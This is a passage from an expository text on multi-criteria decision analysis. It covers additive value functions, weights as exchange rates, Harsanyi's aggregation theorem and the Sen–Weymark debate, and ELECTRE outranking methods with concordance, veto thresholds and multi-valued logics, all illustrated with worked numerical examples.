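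| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 70 | 0 | 65 | 135 |
| y | 60 | 100 | 60 | 220 |
| z | 0 | 55 | 70 | 125 |

The overall relation ranks y first, x second and z third. The totals for x and y don't depend on z, so adding or removing z can't change their order, as it could under Borda's rule. Their order can change, though, if the analyst rescales the scores to fit each new list of alternatives without adjusting the weights.

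When the sources are values, decision analysts call V an additive value function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic account of how to build one. When the sources are stakeholders, V is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it. When the sources are scenarios, the weights are probabilities and V is expected utility. Bouyssou and Vincke point out that the theory has the same structure for values and for scenarios. In both cases it starts from a weak order and adds the condition that what two alternatives have in common does not affect how they compare.

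Alice, who was deciding whether to submit a conference paper, had a ranking for each scenario but no probabilities. Suppose she now gives every possible result a utility between 0 and 100:

| | Accepted, later fare affordable | Accepted, later fare too high | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit and buy the ticket now | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Submit and wait | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| Do not submit | 40 | 40 | 40 |

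If she puts the chance of acceptance at 30 per cent, and expects an affordable fare in two out of three cases where she is accepted, the three scenarios have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Buying now has an expected utility of 30, waiting 45.5 and not submitting 40, so she should submit and wait. With a 60 per cent chance of acceptance the figures are 60, 56 and 40, and she should submit and buy now. With a 10 per cent chance they are 10, 38.5 and 40, and she should not submit. Her best choice changes with the probabilities, even though her rankings within each scenario stay the same.

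Utilities of this kind are defined by gambles. The 40 for staying at home means that Alice would be indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best result and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, such numbers exist, and choosing the zero and the unit fixes them. Colorni and Tsoukiàs conclude that an analyst never needs to ask directly how strong a preference is, because the analyst can work it out from comparisons between a gamble and a sure thing.

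Morton distinguishes these utilities from the scores in a value function, which are meant to express strength of preference without reference to risk. Questions about gambles are necessary when the alternatives are themselves uncertain, but many people find them confusing, and they can seem irrelevant in a choice between known alternatives.

### Equal steps

A ranking is easy to obtain, but turning it into numbers that can be added is difficult. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* starts with someone on a desert island who wants to measure rods. The islander can rank the rods by standing each pair side by side to see which is longer. To get lengths, the islander makes copies of one standard rod and lays them end to end. A rod longer than seven copies and shorter than eight has a length between 7 and 8.

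An analyst can use a fixed step on one source as the unit for measuring preferences on another, since preferences can't be laid end to end as lengths can. This produces a standard sequence, a series of levels separated by steps of equal value.

Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, illustrate the method with Thierry, a student who loves sports cars and has little money. The analyst asks him to imagine a car that costs €16,500 and takes 29.5 seconds in an acceleration test. The analyst then asks what time an otherwise identical car costing €17,500 would need for him to be indifferent between the two. He answers 29.2 seconds.

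Let c be his value for cost and t his value for acceleration. Everything else about the two cars is the same and cancels out, provided that it doesn't affect how he trades cost against acceleration. His answer therefore means that

c(16,500) + t(29.5) = c(17,500) + t(29.2),

or, after rearranging,

t(29.2) − t(29.5) = c(16,500) − c(17,500).

The improvement from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds is worth exactly as much to him as the saving from €17,500 to €16,500. The analyst then repeats the question with a cheaper car that takes 29.2 seconds, and Thierry answers 28.9. Since the step in cost is the same as before, the improvement from 29.2 to 28.9 has the same value as the one from 29.5 to 29.2. Further questions give 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1 seconds, and questions about slower cars give 30 and 31. Counting the steps from the slowest car gives a scale:

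| Seconds | 31 | 30 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 28.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Thierry would pay as much to get from 28.9 to 28.7 seconds as to get from 31 to 30. An analyst who scored the cars in proportion to their times would value the second improvement five times as much as the first.

The analyst measures pick-up, brakes and roadholding against the same €1,000 step, then measures cost against a step in acceleration. All five scales then have the same unit, so their values can be added without separate weights. The more a feature matters to Thierry, the more steps its range covers.

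### Bisection

Standard sequences take many questions. A shortcut is to score each source separately and connect the sources afterwards. In Morton's example, a buyer is choosing among five houses priced between £120,000 and £220,000. The lowest price scores 100 and the highest scores 0. The analyst asks the buyer which price in between divides the range into two reductions of equal value. If the buyer says £180,000, then a drop from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth as much to them as a drop from £180,000 to £120,000, so £180,000 scores 50. Dividing each half in the same way gives the prices that score 25 and 75, and the analyst can continue until the curve is detailed enough.

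A straight line between the two end prices would have given £180,000 a score of 40. Many ready-made indices scale all their data from 0 to 100 this way. Morton warns that this arithmetic contains no information about anybody's preferences. A value function has to come from questioning a person.

Some clients dislike giving numbers. The MACBETH method lets them describe the difference between two options in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and its software finds scores that fit the descriptions. The software also detects inconsistent answers, for instance when a client strongly prefers a to b and b to c, but only weakly prefers a to c.

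These shortcuts rest on weaker evidence than a standard sequence does. Thierry only said when he would be indifferent between two cars, which one could in principle check by offering him the cars. The house buyer has to compare two improvements in price, and no choice between houses directly reveals this comparison. Morton accepts that strength of preference is unobservable in this sense, but defends it as an idea that most people find natural when they examine their own feelings.

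### Weights as rates of exchange

After bisection, 100 points on cost and 100 points on size each represent the full range from the worst level to the best. Bisection doesn't establish whether moving from worst to best is worth the same on both, so in swing weighting people compare those two improvements directly.

The buyer imagines a house that is as bad as possible in every respect. It costs £220,000, lies in the outermost zone of the city, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve one feature to its best level. The buyer first chooses the reduction in price to £120,000, then the move to the central zone, then the increase to 700 square feet, and last of all the character. The analyst next asks how much each improvement is worth as a fraction of the first, and the buyer says 0.85 for the location, 0.50 for the size and 0.30 for the character. These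 are the swing weights. Combined with Morton's scores, they give the following totals:

| | Cost | Closeness | Character | Size | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| House 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 148.5 |
| House 2 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 67 | 173 |
| House 3 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 145 |
| House 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| House 5 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 67 | 143 |

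House 2 wins without being the cheapest, the largest or the most central.

The buyer can check a weight with an actual trade-off. For example, the buyer compares a small house at £120,000 with an otherwise identical large one at £220,000. The buyer prefers the small one, so the analyst raises its price until the buyer has no preference, which happens at £180,000. The small house is then 50 points ahead on cost and 100 points behind on size, so a point on size is worth half a point on cost, which agrees with the weight of 0.50.

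Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies. Just as the exchange rate between the pound and the yen depends on what a pound and a yen are, a weight depends on what range of money or space the analyst sets equal to 100 points. If the most expensive house on the list had cost £180,000, the full swing on cost would have been worth only half as much, and cost would have needed a weight of 0.50 instead of 1.00, even though the buyer cared about money just as much as before.

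If the analyst asks "how important is cost?", the buyer will probably give the same answer for both lists, and it will be wrong for at least one of them. For this reason, Morton calls such questions meaningless, even though people answer them readily, and Bouyssou and Pirlot consider them a common and serious mistake. Someone designing a railway gains nothing by asking whether money is more important than lives, but can ask how much to spend on a safety device that would save a certain number of lives on average.

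The running example shows that misreading a weight can change the winner. Suppose source 2 had used a scale from 0 to 10, so that x, y and z scored 0, 10 and 5.5 instead of 0, 100 and 55. With a weight of 1 for every source, x would total 135, y 130 and z 75.5, and x would win. Giving source 2 a weight of 10 restores the original totals. This weight only converts source 2's larger points into the points the other sources use; it doesn't make source 2 ten times as important. The equal weights in the original table are likewise a substantive claim that a point is worth the same on every source.

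The word "weight" encourages people to mistake the number for a criterion's general importance. Clients may protest that safety has a very low weight, when it is low because all the alternatives are about equally safe. Morton suggests speaking of the weight of a swing, which makes it clearer what the number refers to. Even with careful wording, people's answers vary with the method of questioning.

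### Harsanyi's theorem

When the sources are people, no one feels both sides of each trade-off as the house buyer did. We therefore need another reason to add up their scores instead of, say, ranking alternatives by how the worst-off person fares. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, found one in the theory of risk.

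His theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Everybody uses the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover people who disagree about the chances. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions as follows:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
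- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If every person finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if at least one of them also finds A strictly better, so does the group. This is the Pareto condition.

Under these conditions, one can scale each person's utility so that the group ranks lotteries by the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

The proof represents each lottery by a list of its expected utilities, one for each person. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto condition the group is too. The group's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the list.

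If a fair coin decides between lotteries A and B, then in expected utility theory each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for A and B. The same holds for the group, since it also follows expected utility theory. So the formula that turns lists of individual utilities into group utilities must turn the average of two lists into the average of the two group utilities, and likewise for weighted averages when the chances are unequal. Only weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, always do this. The Pareto condition then ensures that all the weights can be positive.

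Suppose the three sources in the running example are people and the scores are their utilities. A fair coin toss between x and y gives them expected utilities of 65, 50 and 62.5. These add up to 177.5, exactly halfway between the totals for x and y, as the argument requires. If the group's utility is instead the score of the worst-off person, it is 0 for x and 60 for y, so it should be 30 for the toss. But the lowest of the three expected utilities is 50. A group that cares only about the worst-off person must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

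Some people would gladly give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 against applying expected utility theory to the group. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to one indivisible good, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the group must also be indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

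The theorem also does not determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so a sum of utilities depends on the units chosen for different people. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum, in which one person's welfare might count for more than another's. In *A welfarist version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which it does not matter who holds which preferences.

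In another argument that bears on the weights, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has to rank states of society without knowing which member he or she will be, with an equal chance of being each one. For this observer, each stakeholder is a scenario, and the equal weights are equal probabilities.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi presented his results as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about utilities derived from gambles and does not connect them with amounts of welfare. John Weymark later stated the objection formally.

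Adding utilities in Harsanyi's way can lead to a different choice than adding welfare. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 81 and 1 under policy A, and 36 each under policy B. Suppose also that both are cautious about risking their own welfare, so that the utilities that predict their choices among gambles are the square roots of their welfare levels. The utilities add up to 10 under A (9 + 1) and 12 under B (6 + 6), so a group that adds them with equal weights picks B. A utilitarian picks A, because total welfare is 82 under A and only 72 under B.

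Square roots and welfare levels rank the outcomes in the same order for each person, so choices among sure outcomes can't show which of them measures welfare. Choices among gambles do single out the square roots, but only as the numbers whose averages predict those choices. According to Sen and Weymark, a further argument is needed to show that the square roots also measure how well a person's life is going. Colorni and Tsoukiàs's proposal to construct strengths of preference from gambles has the same problem, since a client's answers may reflect a dislike of risk as well as the size of the differences.

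Harsanyi could not see what Sen wanted. He replied that if we agree to choose policies by adding up these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians. Sen illustrated the disagreement with an imaginary conversation. One character, apparently speaking for Harsanyi, asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not utilities derived from gambles. The other, apparently speaking for Sen, answers that they express his own views, reached by introspection, about levels of welfare and the gaps between them.

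Greaves calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup" and defends Harsanyi on the ground that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but usage didn't settle whether one gain was exactly twice as large as another. If she is right, Harsanyi had no independent scale to misrepresent. He proposed one way of making a vague notion exact and then showed that utilitarianism, so defined, follows from his conditions.

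Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and suppose that it can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The riskless ranking then has two additive representations, one as a sum of welfare and one as a sum of utilities. When the options are varied enough, additive representations of the same ranking can differ only in their zeros and in a common unit, so the welfare and utility scales must otherwise agree. This is a strong argument against utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions but distinguish welfare from utility, though a weaker one against people who are not utilitarians.

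In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considers an earlier defence of Harsanyi's interpretation by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but denies that this is enough to justify the interpretation.

An analyst doesn't have to settle what "welfare" means, but does have to know how the stakeholders' scores were obtained. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding scores that were obtained from gambles. If the stakeholders instead rated the alternatives from 0 to 100 or answered bisection questions, the analyst needs a separate argument for adding the scores, because the theorem doesn't cover them.

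### What the client has to provide

The additive form requires difficult judgements from the client, and Bouyssou and Pirlot list the problems with using standard sequences to obtain them. The questions are about imaginary alternatives, which are harder to judge than real ones. The client must also state exact indifference, which people are less sure of than a preference. Each question starts from the previous answer, so an early error spreads through the scale. The method also needs sources that vary continuously, since a client with only three grades of brakes to choose from may find that none exactly balances €1,000. For these reasons analysts seldom use standard sequences, and the simpler methods they do use are less well founded. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* accordingly reserves full value functions for projects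 requiring high rigour and allows direct ratings elsewhere.

A client who only wants to choose from a short list can do so without building a model of his preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who is comparing five offices by commuting time, access for clients, services, size and rent. Two of the offices are clearly worse than others, which leaves b, c and d. The consultant makes a series of even swaps, each of which changes an office in two respects but leaves it exactly as good as before. For example, he would accept five more minutes of commuting in office c if another 8 per cent of his clients lived nearby. This gives c the same commuting time as the others, so he can ignore commuting. He then deals with services in the same way and finds that c is worse than b. He would pay another $250 a month for an extra 250 square feet in office b, and with that adjustment d is both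 cheaper than b and closer to more clients. He chooses office d after answering four questions.

But if a sixth office comes on the market the next day, the consultant has to answer more questions. With a value function he would only need to look up the new office's scores. A written model is also easier to explain to colleagues who were not present, and they can use it to check which of the numbers they disagree about affect the result. Morton regards this as the real purpose of the exercise, because there is no right answer to find when objectives conflict, and a model can still help people explore the problem before they commit themselves.

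In the running example, we can vary one weight at a time while keeping the other two at 1. Alternative y then loses first place only if the weight of source 2 falls below 0.15, the weight of source 1 rises above 9.5, or the weight of source 3 rises above 10.5. A client who is unsure of the weights can still be fairly confident in y. The order of x and z is much less secure, because z overtakes x once the weight of source 2 exceeds about 1.18.

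## Requiring broad support and allowing a veto

In the running example, majority comparison ranks x above y, but adding the scores ranks y above x. An analyst may reasonably leave x and y uncompared if they are unwilling to ignore a gap of 100 points but can't show that points are comparable across sources.

In 1968, the French operations researcher Bernard Roy turned this caution into a method called ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice translating reality". It grew into a family of methods in which x outranks y only if enough sources support the claim "x is at least as good as y" and none opposes it too strongly.

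In *Aggregating Preferences with Positive and Negative Reasons*, Öztürk and Tsoukiàs describe two applicants for a master's course, here called Anna and Boris. Anna has good marks in everything except mathematics. Boris has average marks in every class, so he is definitely better than Anna in mathematics but worse in everything else. Mathematics is very important for the course, but not important enough to decide between them on its own. Averaging the marks may rank them equally, although their profiles are completely different. Majority rule over the classes ranks Anna first, which the admissions committee cannot accept.

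Giving mathematics more weight in the vote can't reproduce the committee's view, which is that neither applicant is better and that they are not equally good either. Suppose there are four other classes with a weight of 1 each. Anna wins if mathematics has a weight below 4, Boris wins because of mathematics alone if the weight is above 4, and they tie if it is exactly 4. The committee wants a bad mark in mathematics to be able to stop Anna from winning without being able to make Boris win.

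The United Nations Security Council has separate rules for support and veto. A resolution needs votes from at least nine of the fifteen members, and any permanent member can veto it. A permanent member can therefore defeat a resolution alone, but it cannot pass one alone because it has only one vote toward the nine.

Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke, in *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons*, see an unwritten version of the same rule in parliaments. When a bill provokes mass protest, a government with a slim majority will often amend the parts that the minority objects to. The minority can't impose its own policy, but it can sometimes stop the majority's. The majority has a reason to respect this, because it may need the same protection later. The idea also suits scenarios. A plan that does slightly better than another in most futures, but would ruin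 the client in one of them, is hard to call "at least as good".

### Concordance and discordance

Let gⱼ(x) be the score of x on source j, and wⱼ the weight of that source. The concordance index c(x, y) is the share of the total weight that supports "x is at least as good as y":

c(x, y) = (sum of wⱼ over the sources with gⱼ(y) − gⱼ(x) ≤ qⱼ) / (sum of all the weights)

The indifference threshold for source j is qⱼ. If y leads x by no more than qⱼ on source j, the lead is too small to matter and the source still supports x. The statement passes the concordance test if c(x, y) is at least γ, the concordance threshold, which analysts usually set between 1/2 and 1.

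Discordance concerns the sources on which y leads. Source j vetoes the statement if the gap gⱼ(y) − gⱼ(x) is at least vⱼ, its veto threshold. (Tsoukiàs and colleagues require the gap to exceed vⱼ, which makes a difference only when the two are exactly equal.) So x outranks y when

c(x, y) ≥ γ, and gⱼ(y) − gⱼ(x) < vⱼ for every source j.

The weights here are voting power, whereas the weights in an additive model are exchange rates. Stretching a source's scale therefore changes its thresholds but not its weight.

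For the running example, let the three sources have equal weights, with no indifference threshold, a concordance threshold of 2/3 and a veto threshold of 60 on every source.

| Statement | Supporting sources | Concordance | Largest gap against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is at least as good as y | 1, 3 | 2/3 | 100 (source 2) | Vetoed |
| y is at least as good as x | 2 | 1/3 | 10 (source 1) | Too little support |
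| y is at least as good as z | 1, 2 | 2/3 | 10 (source 3) | Holds |
| z is at least as good as y | 3 | 1/3 | 60 (source 1) | Too little support and vetoed |
| z is at least as good as x | 2, 3 | 2/3 | 70 (source 1) | Vetoed |
| x is at least as good as z | 1 | 1/3 | 55 (source 2) | Too little support |

The only outranking is y over z, and x is incomparable to both. The majority cycle has gone because vetoes blocked two of its three comparisons. The gap of 100 points on source 2 stops x from outranking y, but y would still need a second supporting source to outrank x.

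If the veto threshold is raised to 80, the gap of 70 points on source 1 no longer blocks z, so z outranks x. Since y still outranks z, transitivity would require y to outrank x. Only source 2 supports that, so the relation is intransitive.

Intransitivity of this kind is normal in this approach. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), in *An axiomatic analysis of concordance-discordance relations*, call the hope for outranking methods that always give well-behaved relations "unfortunately somewhat chimeric". Results like Arrow's show that requiring the relations to be well behaved forces a very uneven distribution of importance among the sources. An analyst who needs a choice or a ranking therefore has to apply a second procedure to the outranking relation. One such procedure looks for a kernel, a set of alternatives that do not outrank each other, where every alternative outside the set is outranked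 by at least one inside it.

*A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) notes that the relations in two main versions of the method, ELECTRE I and ELECTRE III, still respect dominance. If x outranks y, it continues to do so when x improves on one source and stays the same on the rest.

### Four kinds of difference

Outranking methods long lacked axioms, which critics saw as one of their main weaknesses. Bouyssou and Pirlot supplied a set. They start with only an overall relation among alternatives that have a level on each source, and identify the conditions this relation must satisfy for some combination of concordance and veto to have produced it.

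Their framework covers many rules at once. It says that x is at least as good as y exactly when

F(p₁(x₁, y₁), p₂(x₂, y₂), …, pₙ(xₙ, yₙ)) ≥ 0.

Here pⱼ(xⱼ, yⱼ) measures the difference between the levels of x and y on source j, and swapping the levels reverses its sign. The function F combines the differences and never decreases when one of them shifts in favour of x. If F adds them up, the result can be an additive value function. Majority comparison also fits this form, with pⱼ equal to 1, 0 or −1.

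The differences don't have to come from a measuring scale, because the overall relation reveals how they compare. On a given source, one difference is at least as large as another if putting the first in place of the second never destroys a comparison that held before. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that a reflexive relation comes from concordance and veto if and only if it meets four conditions, which amount to the following:

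- On each source, this test can compare any two differences.
- If one difference is not at least as large as another, then its reverse is at least as large as the reverse of the other.
- All favourable differences on a source count the same.
- All unfavourable differences on a source count the same, except those that rule out the comparison whatever happens on the other sources.

None of the four conditions follows from the other three. If three more conditions hold, the levels on each source can be put in a single order that fits both the ordinary comparisons and the vetoes, which brings the result close to ELECTRE as analysts use it.

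These relations differ from others in how few kinds of difference they recognise. On source 1 of the running example, the possible differences are 70, 60, 10, 0, −10, −60 and −70. An additive rule treats all seven differently. Majority comparison distinguishes three kinds: a lead, a tie and a deficit. Outranking with a veto threshold of 60 distinguishes four, because it treats all leads alike but separates the tolerable deficit (−10) from the two intolerable ones (−60 and −70).

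*Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) studies rules under which a preference depends only on which sources favour each side. Such rules, like the neutrality condition in the single-profile versions of Arrow's theorem, can force an analyst to treat a grave difference in safety like a trivial one. A veto lets the analyst treat the grave difference differently without measuring every difference in safety.

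The axioms describe what a person commits to by accepting an outranking relation, but they don't show that a client ought to accept one. They cover only relations in which each comparison either holds or fails, and they don't provide a way to turn the relation into a recommendation. Bouyssou and Pirlot thought experimenters could test the conditions on people's actual preferences, but had not begun to do so themselves.

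### Lack of support and outright objection

Colorni and Tsoukiàs's fourth check, for explicit negative preferences, matters when a client denies that x is at least as good as y. The client may think there are too few reasons for x, or that there is a definite reason against it. If the client distinguishes these reasons for denial, the analyst needs a method that can record both.

The Security Council's voting rule shows why voters may need a third option besides yes and no. Nine elected members can pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstain, because an abstention only withholds support. But if a permanent member uses its veto, the resolution fails even if the other fourteen members vote for it.

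Tsoukiàs and colleagues propose to record the reasons for a statement and the reasons against it separately. In an outranking method, the concordance test can establish the positive reasons and the veto the negative ones. This gives four possible truth values, and all four occur in the running example with a veto threshold of 60:

| Truth value | Enough positive reasons? | Enough negative reasons? | Case |
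|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No | y is at least as good as z |
| False | No | Yes | z is at least as good as y |
| Contradictory | Yes | Yes | x is at least as good as y |
| Unknown | No | No | y is at least as good as x |

The ordinary outranking relation accepts the first statement and treats the other three alike, as comparisons that don't hold. An analyst who distinguishes among those three can give the client more useful advice. A majority supports the statement that x is at least as good as y, so the client should check whether the gap of 100 points on source 2 is right, or whether a change to x could reduce it. No source vetoes the reverse statement, which only lacks a second supporter. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs therefore suggest that a recommendation may be a list of conflicts to examine before anyone decides.

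The label "unknown" means only that neither the reasons for nor the reasons against are sufficient. It can mislead, since the analyst knows every score in the example.

The same four values can arise on a single source when the scores themselves are uncertain. In one of Tsoukiàs and colleagues' models, there is a positive reason for "x is at least as good as y" if the highest possible score of x reaches the lowest possible score of y. There is a negative reason if y could be better than x by more than a fixed amount. With that amount set at 30, we might have:

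| Possible scores of x | Possible scores of y | "x is at least as good as y" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 50 to 65 | True |
| 10 to 20 | 50 to 60 | False |
| 20 to 80 | 30 to 70 | Contradictory |
| 40 to 45 | 50 to 60 | Unknown |

In the third row, x could be better than y but could also be 50 points worse. In the fourth, x is certainly worse, but by no more than 20 points.

Two alternatives can now be incomparable for different reasons, depending on the truth values of the two statements about them, one for each direction of the comparison. The alternatives are in conflict if both statements are false, but if both are unknown, there is too little information to compare them. In *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke combine the four possible truth values of each statement and obtain ten basic relations.

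Their example has five examiners who each give a partial ranking of five candidates, a to e. One candidate is at least as good as another if at least three examiners say so and no more than one strictly prefers the other. If the analyst completes each partial ranking before combining them, b and c rank highest, although three of the five examiners had placed them at the bottom. If the analyst combines the partial rankings directly, almost every pair is incomparable. This result does not distinguish b and c, about whom the examiners said too little, from d and e, about whom they strongly disagreed.

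The distinction is more valuable when an analyst combines preferences in several stages, for instance by first combining each stakeholder's values and then combining the results across stakeholders. Tsoukiàs and colleagues point out that passing a plain outranking relation from stage to stage soon leaves almost no comparisons. Forcing a ranking at each stage avoids this but introduces distortions of unknown size. Keeping the positive and negative reasons separate until the last stage still loses some information, but it lets the client see where each objection came from.

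### Seven truth values

Greco and Słowiński (2024), in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding in a new seven-valued logic*, distinguish doubt caused by imprecise weights from doubt caused by conflicting points of view, though the two often occur together. In their example, a dean compares students by a weighted sum of their marks in mathematics, physics, literature and philosophy. The dean considers three perspectives. One gives all subjects equal weight, one favours the sciences slightly, and one favours them heavily. Within each perspective, every weight may vary by up to 15 per cent.

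In a given perspective, "S is at least as good as T" is true if it holds for all the permitted weights, false if it fails for all of them, and unknown otherwise. The results from the three perspectives then determine the overall truth value:

| Overall value | Results in the three perspectives |
|---|---|
| True | True in all |
| Sometimes true | True in one or two, unknown in the rest |
| Unknown | Unknown in all |
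| Contradictory | True in one or two, false in the rest |
| Fully contradictory | True in one, false in one, unknown in one |
| Sometimes false | False in one or two, unknown in the rest |
| False | False in all |

One student has marks of 80, 90, 50 and 70 in the four subjects, and another has 70, 80, 80 and 70. With equal weights, their weighted averages are 72.5 and 75, and the second student, who is better at literature, stays ahead however the weights vary within their limits. With a heavy emphasis on science, the averages are 80 and 75, and the first student, who is better at science, always stays ahead. With a slight emphasis on science, both average 75, so a small change in the weights can favour either. The statement that the first student is at least as good as the second is therefore fully contradictory.

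The seven values reduce to the earlier four if "sometimes true" counts as true, "sometimes false" as false, and both kinds of contradiction as one. However, a contradiction here doesn't require a grave objection. If one perspective puts a student half a mark ahead and another puts the same student half a mark behind, the two contradict each other as long as no permitted change in the weights reverses either result. Greco and Słowiński's logic is therefore useful for locating disagreement but cannot replace a veto threshold. They also apply it to outranking relations, where each perspective can have its own vetoes.

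### Finding out whether a client has negative preferences

Colorni and Tsoukiàs allow an analyst to learn a client's preferences by asking directly or by observing what the client does. Past decisions are a good place to start. If a hospital has repeatedly turned down applicants who led on nearly every criterion, the analyst can check whether those applicants shared one serious weakness.

In an interview, the analyst can take a comparison the client rejects and ask whether more support would change the answer. For the admissions committee, this means supposing that Anna had the maximum mark in every class except mathematics. If the committee then agrees that she is at least as good as Boris, her other strengths can offset her weakness in mathematics. If it still refuses, there may be a veto.

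Alternatively, mathematics may be so important that no group of classes is sufficient without it. Any deficit in mathematics, however small, would then block Anna. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that such a pattern can be described equally well with or without a veto. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst should keep Anna's other marks at the maximum and shrink her deficit in mathematics. If the committee accepts a deficit of 20 points but refuses one of 40, only large deficits block her, and the veto threshold lies between 20 and 40 points.

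The question is worth repeating from a different starting point, because a fall from 60 to 20 in mathematics may be intolerable when a fall from 100 to 60 is not. *Electre-Score* (2019) allows for this by letting the veto threshold vary with the level of performance.

The analyst should also ask whether the client objects to ranking one alternative above another or to the alternative itself, as with the nurse who has no training in oncology. If two candidates for the cancer ward both lack the training, the gap between them is zero and no veto arises, so one may outrank the other although neither can do the job. The analyst should remove alternatives that fail such a minimum requirement before the comparisons begin.

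### Arbitrary thresholds

Critics can fairly point out that the result depends on numbers that nobody can determine exactly. In the running example, changing only the veto threshold gives four different relations:

| Veto threshold on every source | Comparisons that hold |
|---|---|
| 10 or less | None |
| Above 10 and up to 70 | y outranks z |
| Above 70 and up to 100 | y outranks z, z outranks x |
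| Above 100 | y outranks z, z outranks x, x outranks y |

The indifference threshold can matter even more. If the veto threshold is set back to 60 and the analyst ignores gaps of up to 5 points, Source 3 also supports "y is at least as good as x" and "x is at least as good as z", because it scores the options in each pair only 5 points apart. Both statements then have two supporters and no veto against them. The single comparison becomes a complete ranking, y, x, z, which is also the ranking that comes from adding the scores.

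One reply is that the exact weights and threshold matter less than they seem to. They are a convenient way to specify which groups of criteria are strong enough, and an analyst can ask a client about the groups directly. Tsoukiàs and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. With a concordance threshold of 0.7, the first two criteria together are sufficient, and no other pair is. With a threshold of 0.6, the first and third are also sufficient. In the running example, any threshold above 1/3 and up to 2/3 makes every pair of sources sufficient.

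This reply works well for concordance but does not help with the veto. For the veto, the analyst can look for comparisons that hold across a wide range of thresholds. In the table above, y outranks z in every row but the first, so the client can rely on that comparison, but the comparison of z with x is sensitive to the threshold.

Another reply is to replace the sudden jumps with gradual changes. ELECTRE III, which Roy published in 1978, adds a preference threshold p between the indifference threshold and the veto threshold. As the gap against a statement grows from q to p, a source's support falls steadily from full to none. As the gap grows further from p to v, its discordance d rises from 0 to 1:

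d = (gap − p) / (v − p)

The statement then gets a degree of credibility between 0 and 1. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) starts with the concordance index c and multiplies it by (1 − d)/(1 − c) for each source whose discordance d exceeds c.

The claim "z is at least as good as x" has a concordance of 2/3 and a gap of 70 points on source 1. If p is 20 and the veto threshold is 80, the discordance is 50/60, or about 0.83, and the credibility is 2/3 × (0.17/0.33), or about 0.33. The credibility is 0 with a veto threshold of 70, and 2/3 with a threshold of 95 or more. Small changes in the threshold now have small effects on the credibility. But if the client needs a yes or no, the analyst has to choose a cutting level, commonly between 0.5 and 1, and a small change in the veto threshold can again reverse the answer. With a cutting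 level of 0.6, z outranks x once the veto threshold passes about 91.

An analyst can also use intervals to represent imperfect information about the scores and parameters, as in a 2019 method mentioned in *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization* (2021).

### The power to block

A veto lets one source block a ranking that all the others support. Under some counting rules that avoid cycles, a source can do this whenever it strictly prefers the other option, however slightly. In an outranking method, a source can block a ranking only when it favors the other option by a large margin, and the veto leaves the two options incomparable rather than ranking them the opposite way.

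This is a reasonable defence, but calling two options incomparable doesn't help a client who has to choose between them. If many sources have low veto thresholds, as in the first row of the table, no option outranks another. If the sources are stakeholders who supply their own scores, any of them can create a veto by exaggerating the gap between two options.

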